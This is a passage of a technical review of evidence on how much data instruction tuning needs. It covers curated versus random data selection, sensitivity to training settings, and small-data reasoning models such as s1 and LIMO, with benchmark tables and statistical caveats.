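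The experiments used the open models SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval. On GSM8K, the untuned models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. In the methods that use examples, the scripts alone take up 2,800 to 3,700 bits, so the examples can only be a small part of those 4,358 bits. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%. In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a score based on overlap with a reference translation. IFEval needed longer programs, and the models reached their best scores at a little over 1.25 megabytes.

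These are tiny amounts next to the terabytes of text used in pretraining. Part of the early jump on GSM8K is probably due to answer format. A base model given a bare question may not answer in the form the test requires, and a couple of examples are enough to fix that.

### Prompting a base model

Prompting is the limiting case of the small-data claim, because it doesn't change the model. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues argued that a carefully designed prompt can make a base model follow instructions. Their method, URIAL, puts an explanation of the task and a few worked examples before the question. If this worked as well as tuning, it would strongly support the idea that the base model already had the abilities of an assistant.

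Vergara-Browne and colleagues included URIAL among their methods, with a handwritten explanation and two examples. Prompting methods gave the best results only for the shortest programs. Training on a subset did better when longer programs were allowed, and adapters did better still at the longest lengths. A few examples in a prompt recover some, but not all, of what tuning achieves.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues questioned URIAL directly in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). Raghavendra and colleagues summarise the result as showing that tuning better base models on instruction data can outperform prompting them. They also object that the evidence for URIAL, like LIMA's, came mainly from chat, where most of the change a model needs is cosmetic.

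### Does the reply answer the scaling results?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that their critics, Raghavendra and colleagues, took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible score, but that a definition with a target score does not imply this. A task can take little information to solve at 72% and a great deal at 90%. With Olmo 3 32B, for example, even the largest programs Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried did not improve much on 78.4%, and they suggest that reaching the top of the scale may take considerably more information.

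This fairly answers the argument that rising curves refute the hypothesis, but it accepts that performance keeps improving with more examples. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no limit on how long a program may be or how high the target must be, so two people can look at the same curve and disagree about whether the hypothesis holds. They also could not measure a task's complexity without a pretrained model, so they have no figure for how much information pretraining supplies.

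A program's length also doesn't show how much work or data it took to find. The adapters were trained on the full training sets of 395,000 problems for mathematics and 37,000 examples for instruction following. A larger model wrote the instruction-following answers, and a checker kept only the correct ones. A one-megabyte adapter may therefore depend on hundreds of thousands of examples. The result supports the view that the finished change to the model is small, but it is little help in deciding how many examples to collect.

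The framework holds up better against another critique. Chen, Perin and colleagues, in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), counted a change as superficial only if retraining the model's final layer could produce it. Retraining that layer wasn't enough for reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, so they concluded that tuning for reasoning is not purely superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran the same method on Olmo 3 7B and found other programs that were shorter and more accurate. Retraining the final layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so its failure is weak evidence about how much a model needs to learn.

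Some of their other results are harder to reconcile with a superficial change. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the model's weights, so the program amounted to a complete retrained copy of the model. After its developers' full post-training, the model scored 82.8%, and making the program longer than about 10,000 bits helped little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making accessible what the model had already learned in pretraining. But none of their programs got the pretrained model near 82.8%, and the developers' post-training used about 150 gigabytes of text, including synthetic questions based on GSM8K's training set, so the model may have learned some of that ability during post-training. The researchers added translation and another reasoning task to check for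 this, but those results don't rule it out for GSM8K.

The case is simpler when the base model lacks the knowledge a task requires. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B on their 100 news events from after its training data ended. Its accuracy on questions that required combining an event with another fact rose from 12% to 37%. The same training raised accuracy from 27% to 55% in a model first tuned on multi-hop questions. Tuning can therefore add usable knowledge, but only if the training data contain it. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' terms, each new fact makes the program longer, so a thousand examples can be enough only when the model already knows nearly everything the task requires.

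## Do curated subsets beat random ones when the comparison is fair?

A developer with a large, mixed collection of instruction data can train on all of it, on a random sample, or on a curated subset. Choosing a subset with a scoring rule takes time and often money, while random sampling takes almost none. The rule is worth using only if its subset beats a random one of the same size after equally good training.

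### Three rules for choosing examples

AlpaGasus keeps the Alpaca examples that ChatGPT graded highest for accuracy. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare models on 730 prompts from four existing test sets. LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters did better when tuned on the filtered data than on either the full dataset or a random subset of about 9,000 examples. When the grade cutoff was lowered to 4.0, which kept about 39,000 examples, the tuned model beat the full-data model on only two of the four test sets.

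They also ran four tests with reference answers: BBH (hard reasoning tasks), DROP (reading), HumanEval (coding) and MMLU.

| Test | 7B, random | 7B, filtered | 7B, all data | 13B, random | 13B, filtered | 13B, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 31.9 | 33.8 | 33.0 | 38.6 | 38.9 | 38.7 |
| DROP | 25.9 | 26.0 | 25.9 | 33.4 | 34.4 | 33.8 |
| HumanEval | 11.6 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 15.2 | 15.9 | 15.7 |
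| MMLU | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.9 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 47.9 |

The filtered subset beats the random one in all eight comparisons, by less than 2 points each time. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the filtered model leads by one problem at each size. On MMLU the full dataset beats the filtered one by about 2 points, which is as large as any gain from filtering.

DEITA uses a more elaborate version of the same idea. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT gives most examples similar grades when it sees them one at a time. They therefore had ChatGPT rewrite the instructions of 2,000 Alpaca examples five times each, making them more complex each time, and then grade all six versions of each instruction side by side. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict these grades so they could score a large pool cheaply, and built a second scorer for response quality in the same way. DEITA then goes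 through the highest-scoring examples and adds one only if its embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a text, differs enough from the embeddings of those already chosen.

With 6,000 examples chosen this way, Mistral 7B scored 7.22 out of 10 on MT-Bench and 80.8% on the original AlpacaEval. Adding DPO on 10,000 preference pairs raised these scores to 7.55 and 90.1%. Liu and colleagues also compared each ingredient with random selection by training LLaMA 13B on 6,000 examples and testing it on MT-Bench. They selected from two pools, one with 300,000 examples from the training data of leading open models and the other with 100,000 examples of lower quality.

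| Selection rule | Better pool | Poorer pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| ChatGPT grades accuracy directly, as in AlpaGasus | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| DEITA's complexity score | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| DEITA's quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| Random, in the diversity experiment | 5.82 | 4.34 |
| DEITA's diversity filter | 6.17 | 4.68 |

Selecting by quality helped more in the poorer pool, where there were more bad examples to avoid. AlpaGasus's rule did worse than random selection in both pools, although Liu and colleagues applied it to only 50,000 examples from each to save money. The random baseline for the poorer pool scored 4.93 in one experiment and 4.34 in another. If both are ordinary random draws, the baseline varied by 0.59 between them, which is more than the diversity filter's gain of 0.34.

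The third rule needs no model. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, sorted Alpaca by response length and kept the 1,000 longest examples. They compared this subset with the full dataset, with LIMA's 1,000 examples and with the 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had graded highest. On 1,030 prompts from five test sets, GPT-4 rated Llama 2 7B tuned on the longest responses above the same model tuned on LIMA's data 46.3% of the time, and below it 28.3% of the time. Counting ties as half, the win rate was 59%. Google's PaLM 2, also used as a judge, favoured the model tuned on the longest responses too.

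ChatGPT gave most of the 1,000 longest examples only 3.5 out of 5, so AlpaGasus's filter would have removed them. Selecting by length and selecting by ChatGPT's score therefore choose almost entirely different examples from the same dataset, yet models trained on either subset beat models trained on the full dataset according to an LLM judge. At most one of the two rules can be a good measure of accuracy.

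The lead is much smaller on a fixed benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares models with GPT-4 Turbo, the model tuned on the longest responses scored 3.2%, while those tuned on LIMA, the full Alpaca dataset and the highest-graded examples all scored 2.7%. That lead is about three prompts out of 805. Having GPT-3.5 rewrite the 1,000 long responses raised the score to 6.0%, above the 5.0% of Meta's own Llama 2 chat model, but that gain came from rewriting the data, not selecting it.

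The comparison with the full dataset also changed the training settings. Zhao and colleagues trained on full Alpaca for 3 epochs and cut examples off at 512 tokens, but trained on the 1,000-example sets for 15 epochs with a limit of 2,048. They were following the settings of earlier papers, but the result can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the training settings. The comparison with LIMA doesn't have this problem because both sets had identical settings.

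### Is the longest-response result only about length?

A model that learned from long responses might win only because of the length bias in LLM judges. Zhao and colleagues offer several arguments against this explanation:

- LIMA's training responses are more than twice as long as Alpaca's 1,000 longest. The two tuned models nevertheless wrote answers of similar length on the 1,030 prompts, and GPT-4 still preferred the Alpaca one.
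- Doubling the maximum answer length for their best model raised its average from 1,801 to 2,478, but its AlpacaEval score went from 7.88% to 7.83%.
- They prevented the models tuned on full Alpaca and on the highest-graded examples from ending an answer before 150 tokens. The answers became about as long as those of the longest-response model, and both judges still preferred the latter.
- They asked Mistral models for a set number of paragraphs, or for as few words as possible, until the answers were about equally long. In one of these comparisons the averages were 184 and 197 tokens. The longest-response model won again.
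- People compared answers to 100 prompts with instructions to ignore length. Of 425 votes, 71% went to the longest-response model over the one tuned on full Alpaca.

The experiment with Mistral prompts is the most convincing, because it changed length without making the answers obviously worse. Preventing a model from stopping is a weaker control, since it makes the model ramble after it has finished answering. The comparison with LIMA is also less clean, because on AlpacaEval the model tuned on the longest responses gave answers a third longer than the LIMA-tuned model's. Together, the experiments show that length alone doesn't explain the preference, but they don't show how much of it would remain if length were equal in every comparison.

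GPT-4 preferred the model tuned on Alpaca's longest responses to the LIMA-tuned model, but the LIMA-tuned model scored higher on a group of multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. The base model averaged 53.1%, the model tuned on the long responses about 1 point more, and the LIMA-tuned model 55.9%. A model tuned on a rewritten version of the long responses did slightly better than the LIMA-tuned model, at 56.4%.

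### Testing the same rules against random subsets

Diddee and Ippolito (*Chasing Random*, 2024) applied these selection rules to datasets other than those their designers had used. They used LLaMA 7B and four pools: Alpaca, Dolly's 15,000 human-written examples, 88,000 examples from FLAN, and 196,000 from Evol-Instruct, in which ChatGPT rewrote instructions to make them harder. From each pool they selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples with AlpaGasus, DEITA, the longest-response rule and instruction-following difficulty (IFD). They also drew three random subsets for each case.

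IFD measures how much an instruction helps a model predict the response. If s(A) is the model's average prediction error on a response A by itself, and s(A|Q) its error when it also sees the instruction Q, then

IFD(Q, A) = s(A|Q) / s(A).

The ratio is close to 1 when the instruction gives the model little help, and the rule keeps the examples with the highest ratios.

Diddee and Ippolito then had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model trained on selected data with the models trained on random data, using 300 AlpacaEval prompts and the length correction. Only DEITA beat random selection consistently, and it lost nearly 15% of its lead when the budget rose from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. On Dolly, IFD was the best selection rule with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a developer who chose a rule in the smaller trial would have picked the wrong one for the larger budget.

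The results also varied with the benchmark. Random subsets did worst on MMLU but were competitive on IFEval and, especially at larger budgets, on the average of seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. Across the selected-data models, IFEval scores and AlpacaEval win rates had almost no correlation at the smallest budget and a nearly negative one at the largest. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the response that follows an instruction, models trained on a full dataset beat those trained on selected or random subsets.

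The rules do seem to find useful examples. Diddee and Ippolito drew extra random subsets only from examples that none of the rules had picked, and models trained on these did worse than all the others in most evaluations. An ordinary random subset contains some of the examples the rules would choose, apparently enough for models trained on it to do nearly as well.

Selection rules also have to score the whole pool, whatever the budget. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that scoring Alpaca costs $13 with AlpaGasus, $34 with DEITA and $111 with IFD, compared with $16 to train on all 52,000 examples. The longest-response rule costs almost nothing. Selection pays off more easily if a developer trains many models on the chosen subset, since they pay for scoring only once.

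Some of the study's settings, however, put the selection rules at a disadvantage. Models trained for three epochs, apparently with 128 examples per update, so models given 1,000 examples had only about 23 updates. The researchers also cut examples off at 512 tokens. The 1,000 longest responses in Evol-Instruct average more than 1,000 tokens, so the longest-response rule lost much of the text it had selected. They chose their training settings by comparing their MMLU scores with published ones, but their target for AlpaGasus, 36.93, is the random subset's score in Chen and colleagues' results. The filtered subset scored 38.78. The study is good evidence that the published gains don't transfer automatically to new pools and budgets, but weaker evidence about how well each rule works with suitable training.

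### Random selection from large pools

The pools in these studies are small by commercial standards. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) selected 10,000 examples from two much larger pools, OpenHermes 2.5 (over a million examples from 16 sources) and the English part of WildChat (more than 440,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT). They left out AlpaGasus and DEITA because grading so many examples with a stronger model would cost too much, and tested six selection rules that don't need one. Two of the rules favour variety across the subset, and the other four, including IFD, score each example individually.

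They tuned Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2 7B and evaluated them only on tests with reference answers: BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU and IFEval. The table gives average scores across the tests. The random column is calculated from the five published runs, with the range in brackets.

| Pool and base model | Five random subsets | Best of six rules | Worst of six rules | Long examples from every cluster | Whole pool |
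|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 | 53.0 (51.6–54.0) | 53.5 | 47.6 | 56.2 | 57.2 |
| OpenHermes, Qwen2 | 58.1 (57.0–59.3) | 59.6 | 54.0 | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 | 53.4 (52.8–54.4) | 54.6 | 51.2 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| WildChat, Qwen2 | 59.2 (58.5–59.6) | 60.5 | 53.8 | 58.6 | 61.7 |

The best of the six rules beats the random average by 0.5 to 1.5 points, but picking the best of six would be expected to give a small gain by chance. The worst rule loses by 2 to 5 points. Xia and colleagues report that no rule was significantly better than random selection, with p-values of 0.30 or more. That test may have had little chance of finding a difference, because it appears to pool scores from tasks with very different averages. On OpenHermes, for example, Qwen2 scores above 80% on GSM8K and below 40% on the strict version of IFEval, so a steady gain of 2 points would be hard to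 detect against the spread between tasks.

The table also gives evidence about the effect of dataset size. Training Llama 3 on all of OpenHermes instead of a random 10,000 examples raised the average score by about 4 points and GSM8K from about 57% to 73%. The full dataset includes a large set of mathematics problems, and a random 10,000 examples contain only a small share of them.

Xia and colleagues argue that in a mixed pool, variety matters more than the quality of each example. To test this, they grouped the OpenHermes examples into clusters of similar instructions and took the highest-scoring examples from every cluster. Clustering raised Llama 3's average from 47.6 to 52.5 and Qwen2's from 54.0 to 57.2 for the rule that picks the examples the model predicts least well. It made less difference to the other three rules and lowered two of their six scores. Even the improved scores are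 below the averages for random selection, so clustering mostly reduced the loss caused by the scoring rules.

Choosing long examples within each cluster worked better. For Llama 3, it beat every random subset on both pools, by 3.2 and 2.2 points on average, and on WildChat it also beat the whole pool. It did not help Qwen2. The experiment had no LLM judge, so a judge's preference for long answers can't explain the gain, which makes this some of the best evidence for the longest-response rule. However, the experiment covers two pools with a single run on each, and the gain may be limited to base models that start out weaker.

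### Selection for a known task

Selection clearly helped when the researchers knew what they were selecting for. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with a pool of 5.8 million examples, the unfiltered sources of the open dataset Tülu 2, and randomly sampled a second pool of 200,000 from it. For each of seven tests, they selected 10,000 examples and tuned Llama 2 7B on them for two epochs. Six of the tests have reference answers and cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding and reading. The seventh is AlpacaEval.

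Their best method, RDS+, needs between tens and hundreds of sample questions and answers from the target task. It works in four steps:

1. Run every example in the pool, and every sample, through the untuned base model.
2. Average the numbers in the model's last layer across the words of each text, giving later words more weight.
3. Measure how similar each pool example is to each sample, by the angle between the two averages.
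4. Go through the samples in turn, adding the most similar unused example for each, until the subset is full.

The table gives the average score over the seven tests. The random figures are means of three runs, and the rest are single runs.

| Selection rule | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Hardest to predict | 34.2 | 30.4 |
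| Middling difficulty to predict | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Similarity, NV embedding model | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Similarity, GTR embedding model | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS (gradient similarity) | 44.2 | not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

A larger pool contains more good examples, so a good rule should do better with it. RDS+ and the GTR rule did, but several others did worse. Random selection should give the same result from either pool because the smaller one is itself a random sample, so small drops mean little. The drops of 2.9 points for IFD and 3.8 for the hardest-to-predict rule are more convincing. A rule that selects for extreme scores will find more oddities in a larger pool, such as garbled or unusually short responses. Xia and colleagues found that the examples IFD selected from OpenHermes had instructions averaging only 42 tokens.

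Without AlpacaEval, the judged test, RDS+ still averages 50.0 when selecting from the large pool, against 45.0 for plain random selection. But unlike random selection, RDS+ used samples of each task to choose its data. The comparison shows that using samples of the target tasks helps selection, but not that RDS+ can identify good data in general.

Ivison and colleagues tested this by choosing a single dataset of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks. With samples from the seven tasks, RDS+ averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection. With samples from WildChat, it averaged 47.8, almost the same as random. With samples from Arena-Hard, it averaged 50.4, but most of that lead came from AlpacaEval. On the other six tests it averaged 48.9, compared with 48.2 for balanced random selection.

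The advantage was also smaller with a better base model and pool. Ivison and colleagues selected 939,000 examples for Llama 3.1 8B from the sources of Tülu 3, a newer dataset. RDS+ averaged 76.1, balanced random selection 74.7 and the official Tülu 3 mixture 73.3. Without AlpacaEval, the lead over balanced random selection falls from 1.4 points to about 0.5. With Arena-Hard samples, RDS+ got the highest AlpacaEval score in the comparison, 84.5, and the lowest average, 67.3. IFD had a similar result in the 326,000-example test. It scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, the judged benchmark, better than Tülu 2's 54.4, but had the lowest average of all. It beat balanced random selection by 14 points on AlpacaEval, although it was 12 points behind on the average of all seven tests.

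Running RDS+ over millions of examples was worth the compute only for selections of about 326,000 or more. Training on a selection of that size, 6% of the pool, gave the same average as training on the whole pool, and selections of more than a million examples did better. These results support the selection claim, but for datasets hundreds of times larger than LIMA's.

### Training settings can reverse the winner

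All these studies judge a dataset by the model trained on it, so the result also depends on how well the training settings suit each dataset. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, tested how much this matters by comparing LIMA's data with Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses. They trained Llama 2 7B on each dataset with all 16 combinations of two common values for four settings: the learning rate (the size of each update), the schedule by which it falls during training, the batch size (the number of examples per update) and the number of epochs (passes through the data). GPT-4o then compared the resulting models on three sets of prompts.

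The longest responses won on all three sets of prompts in five of the 16 settings, and LIMA won on all three in two. The other nine settings gave mixed results. Someone who happened to use one of the two settings where LIMA won could have reported the opposite of Zhao and colleagues' finding without making an obvious mistake. Results for Mistral 7B also varied across settings.

Moon and colleagues also compared models trained on the same data with different settings. On 180 prompts, the LIMA model trained with their first setting beat the one trained with their twelfth 146 times, lost 27 times and tied 7. Its win rate was 83%, compared with the 59% that Zhao and colleagues reported for the longest responses against LIMA. A poor choice of settings can therefore matter much more than the choice between two reasonable datasets.

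Most earlier papers probably trained for too few epochs. Moon and colleagues found ten that had tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 general examples, and seven of them used three epochs. Their learning rates varied by a factor of 5 and their batch sizes by a factor of 16. In Moon and colleagues' tests, 15 epochs clearly beat three with other settings equal, and the best settings they found were a learning rate of 0.00002, a batch size of 256 and 15 epochs. With those settings, they write, the examples with the longest responses "can arguably be considered superior" to LIMA's data, as Zhao and colleagues had reported.

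The detailed results support this reading. In the two settings where LIMA won consistently, the longest-response model was badly trained. It lost 136 to 35 and 145 to 30 to a model trained on the same data with the first setting. LIMA may have won there only because those settings harm training on its data less. But Moon and colleagues used a single LLM judge, with no random baseline and no tests with reference answers, so their study can't establish which dataset produces a more capable model.

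### What a fair comparison requires

None of these studies controls for everything that the others show to matter. A convincing test of a selection rule would need at least the following:

- Several random subsets instead of one. If the pool mixes sources of very different sizes, some of them should be balanced across the sources.
- Training settings for the full dataset that suit its size. Settings borrowed from a study of 1,000 examples may be poor for 50,000, and the reverse.
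- The same search over training settings for every subset, using development prompts kept apart from the final test.
- A list of benchmarks of both kinds, fixed in advance. Otherwise a researcher can find a benchmark on which almost any rule wins.
- More than one pool and budget, including the size at which a developer would use the rule.
- The same information for both sides. If a rule uses samples of the target task, the baseline should too, for instance by drawing at random only from sources relevant to that task.
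- The cost of scoring the pool, added to the cost of training.

The number of runs matters because the gains are small. The five random subsets of OpenHermes gave Llama 3 average scores with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If runs of a selected subset vary as much, the standard error of the difference between two averages of n runs each is

0.92 × √(2 / n).

With one run on each side, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, larger than most of the gains in this section. A researcher would need about seven runs on each side for a true gain of 1 point to be twice the standard error.

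## Did the small-data claims about reasoning models hold up?

Early in 2025, two research teams extended the small-data claim to difficult mathematics with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working, often thousands of words, before answering. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tuned a model on 1,000 worked problems, and Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, tuned the same model on 817. Both teams reported that their models beat o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, on competition problems.

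This looks like stronger evidence than LIMA's because the tests have reference answers. The main test is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a yearly contest for strong high-school students. Each of its 30 problems has a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. A judge's preference for long or polished answers can't raise a score, and guessing almost never works.

### Two sets of about a thousand problems

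Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write the working and answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and every question that the 7B or 32B version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 could already solve. They chose most of the final 1,000 questions by repeatedly picking a subject area at random and drawing a question from it, favouring questions with long working. A grader model marked only 53.6% of the chosen answers as correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

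Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and discarded those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, solved too often. They gathered solutions from people and several models, kept the correct ones, and studied them together to decide what a good solution looks like. As with LIMA, the dataset was small but took a lot of work to select.

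Both teams tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained as an assistant, whereas LIMA started from a base model. The new examples therefore added to all the data Alibaba had used after pretraining. The new examples were also long. The s1 dataset has 4.7 million tokens, about six times as many as LIMA's.

The table gives scores on AIME 2024, on MATH500 (500 competition problems) and on GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions).

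| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, measured by the s1 team | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, measured by the LIMO team | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, made to think longer | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
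| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| o1-preview | unknown | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

A small dataset greatly improved the model. Even against the higher of the two baseline measurements, s1 gained 23 points on AIME.

The "made to think longer" row uses a technique the s1 team call budget forcing. When the model tries to end its working, the program removes the end marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model carries on and sometimes corrects itself. This raised s1's score from 15 solved AIME problems to 17, but the gain came from how the researchers ran the model, not from the tuning data. The abstract's claim to exceed o1-preview "by up to 27%" is a relative figure that includes this gain. The difference on AIME is 12 percentage points, and o1-preview was 14 points ahead on GPQA.

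### Which larger datasets did they beat?

The LIMO paper claims an advantage of 40.5 points over models trained on 100 times as much data. LIMO averaged 72.8 over ten tests, while a model tuned on 100,000 random examples from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems with short solutions, averaged 32.3. But the untuned model averaged 49.9, so tuning on NuminaMath made it worse. The larger dataset was also poor in LIMA's comparison with Alpaca.

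Ye and colleagues also compared LIMO with a model tuned on OpenThoughts-114k, whose examples contain long reasoning written by R1. That model averaged 58.3, still well below LIMO, but some of its results are odd. For example, it scored 39.0 on elementary-school problems, while the untuned model scored 56.7.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, got a much better result from the same larger dataset. Their 32B model averaged 83.7 on AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023 (an easier contest than AIME), compared with 81.3 for LIMO and 70.4 for the LIMO team's version of the larger-data model. LIMO's lead therefore depends on which team's version it is compared with. This doesn't prove that the larger dataset was better, because the two teams trained and scored their models differently.

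The s1 team ran a cleaner comparison by tuning the same model on their whole pool and on 1,000 random examples from it.

| Tuning data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen examples | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

The chosen examples did about as well as the whole pool and took 7 GPU hours instead of 394. They also beat the random sample on all three tests. But according to the published algorithm, the team first took 384 examples directly from older AIME exams, GPQA and MATH, the collection that includes MATH500. The training set therefore leaned towards the same kinds of question as the tests, although it excluded the test questions themselves. Ivison and colleagues found that selection helps most when the researcher knows the target task, which probably explains some of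 s1's lead over random selection.

### How much can 30 problems show?

By the formula used for LIMA's win rates, a score of 57% on 30 problems has a standard error of

√(0.57 × 0.43 / 30) ≈ 0.090,

or 9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about 18 points either way, from 39% to 75%. It includes o1-preview's 44.6% and the 72.6% of DeepSeek's distilled model. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each problem, which reduces the noise from single attempts but not the noise from having only 30 problems. An interval of 5 points either way would take about 380 problems, more than 12 years of AIME.

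Comparing two models on the same problems can be more precise, because an easy exam helps both. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated the difference between models by resampling the problems 10,000 times. When they compared the model trained on the full pool with the one trained on the chosen 1,000 examples, the 95% interval on AIME ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better. They conclude that the full pool "does not offer substantial gains", but the data are compatible with six more solved problems out of 30. The interval on MATH500 is only about 2 points either way, but both models solve 93% of the problems, so extra data had little room to help.

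AIME scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the choice of problems. Muennighoff and colleagues found that scores could change significantly between runs even with randomness switched off. Small numerical differences can change one token deep in a long chain of reasoning and lead the model to a different answer. They report 72.6% for DeepSeek's distilled model on AIME 2024 in their main results, but 58.3% in their appendix.

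Scores also depend on the program that marks the answers. Guha and colleagues marked one model's answers to MATH500 with two standard programs and got scores of 55.0% and 82.2%. On AIME 2025, switching programs raised another model's score from 31.3% to 44.0%. A 10-point gap between two papers may therefore come from the marking alone.

### Had the models already seen the problems?

Contamination can enter through the tuning data or pretraining. To keep it out of the tuning data, Muennighoff and colleagues removed any question that shared eight consecutive words or word pieces with a test question. Guha and colleagues tested their own filter more thoroughly. It missed 12 of the 3,092 test questions they had copied or disguised with changes such as new variable names or reordered sentences.

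Neither filter can be applied to Qwen2.5's pretraining text. AIME 2024 ended on 1 February 2024, and Alibaba released Qwen2.5 that September, so the problems and their solutions had been online for months. The 2025 exam took place after the release, so it is a useful check. The table uses the s1 team's figures. For s1.1, the team kept the same 1,000 questions but had R1, instead of Gemini, write the working.

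| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 56.3 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | 800,000 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| R1 | well over 800,000 | 79.8 | 70.0 |

Every model did worse on the newer exam, including those with far more training data, so the 2025 problems may have been harder. The original s1 lost 23 points, but the standard error of a difference between two 30-problem exams is about 12 points, so some of that drop could be chance. Exposure to the older problems during pretraining can't fully explain the drop, because s1.1 has the same pretraining and lost only 7 points.

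The scores on the new exam are more informative because its problems were too recent to be in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. LIMO and s1.1 solved nearly half of them, so they hadn't just memorised answers. s1.1 also matched a model tuned on 800 times as many examples, which is the best evidence for parity. The match is only approximate because the exam has just 30 problems, and Guha and colleagues report 60.0% for s1.1 on the same exam, three problems more than the s1 team did.

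The change from s1 to s1.1 also shows how much the source of the solutions matters. When Guha and colleagues tuned a model on Claude 3.7's solutions to the same questions, it solved 40.0% of AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for the models tuned on solutions from Gemini and R1.

### Weaker models and other subjects

Ye and colleagues explain LIMO's success with a hypothesis much like LIMA's, that a few good demonstrations are enough to bring out a model's ability to reason if it learned enough mathematics in pretraining. To test this, they tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This older model has the same architecture and size as LIMO's base model, but its pretraining data contained less mathematics and code. After tuning, it scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with LIMO's 57.1% and 94.8%.

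This is good evidence that the success of a small dataset depends on the starting model. It doesn't show what the newer model gained, because better pretraining data could include general mathematical knowledge, many similar problems or some of the test problems themselves. The AIME 2025 results make it less likely that LIMO's success as a whole came from test problems in the pretraining data.

More data can greatly improve a weaker model. Guha and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100,000 examples, and its AIME 2025 score rose from 0.3% to 30.3%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which started out better at mathematics, reached 41.0% with the same data.

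LIMO trained only on mathematical problems, but it also improved on some other tests. It scored almost 19 points higher than the untuned model on GPQA, far more than sampling error would explain. It also improved on several new tests written in Chinese, although its training data contained no Chinese problems. It gained under 4 points on a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions.

Transfer from mathematics to programming seems weaker. When Guha and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 mathematics examples, the version with the best overall score averaged 10.9 on three coding benchmarks, below the untuned model's average of about 17. The best model tuned on coding examples averaged 29.5 on coding and 58.7 on mathematics. A developer who wants a model to reason about both subjects would therefore need examples of each.

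### What more data adds

Guha and colleagues ran the most thorough scaling study of reasoning data. They used more than 1,000 experiments to find good questions and a good model to write the solutions, then tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subsets of the resulting dataset, from about 300 examples to 1.2 million. They searched for suitable training settings at each scale, so the small runs didn't use settings meant for large ones. The table shows the untuned model and two of the larger sizes.

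| Test | Untuned | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
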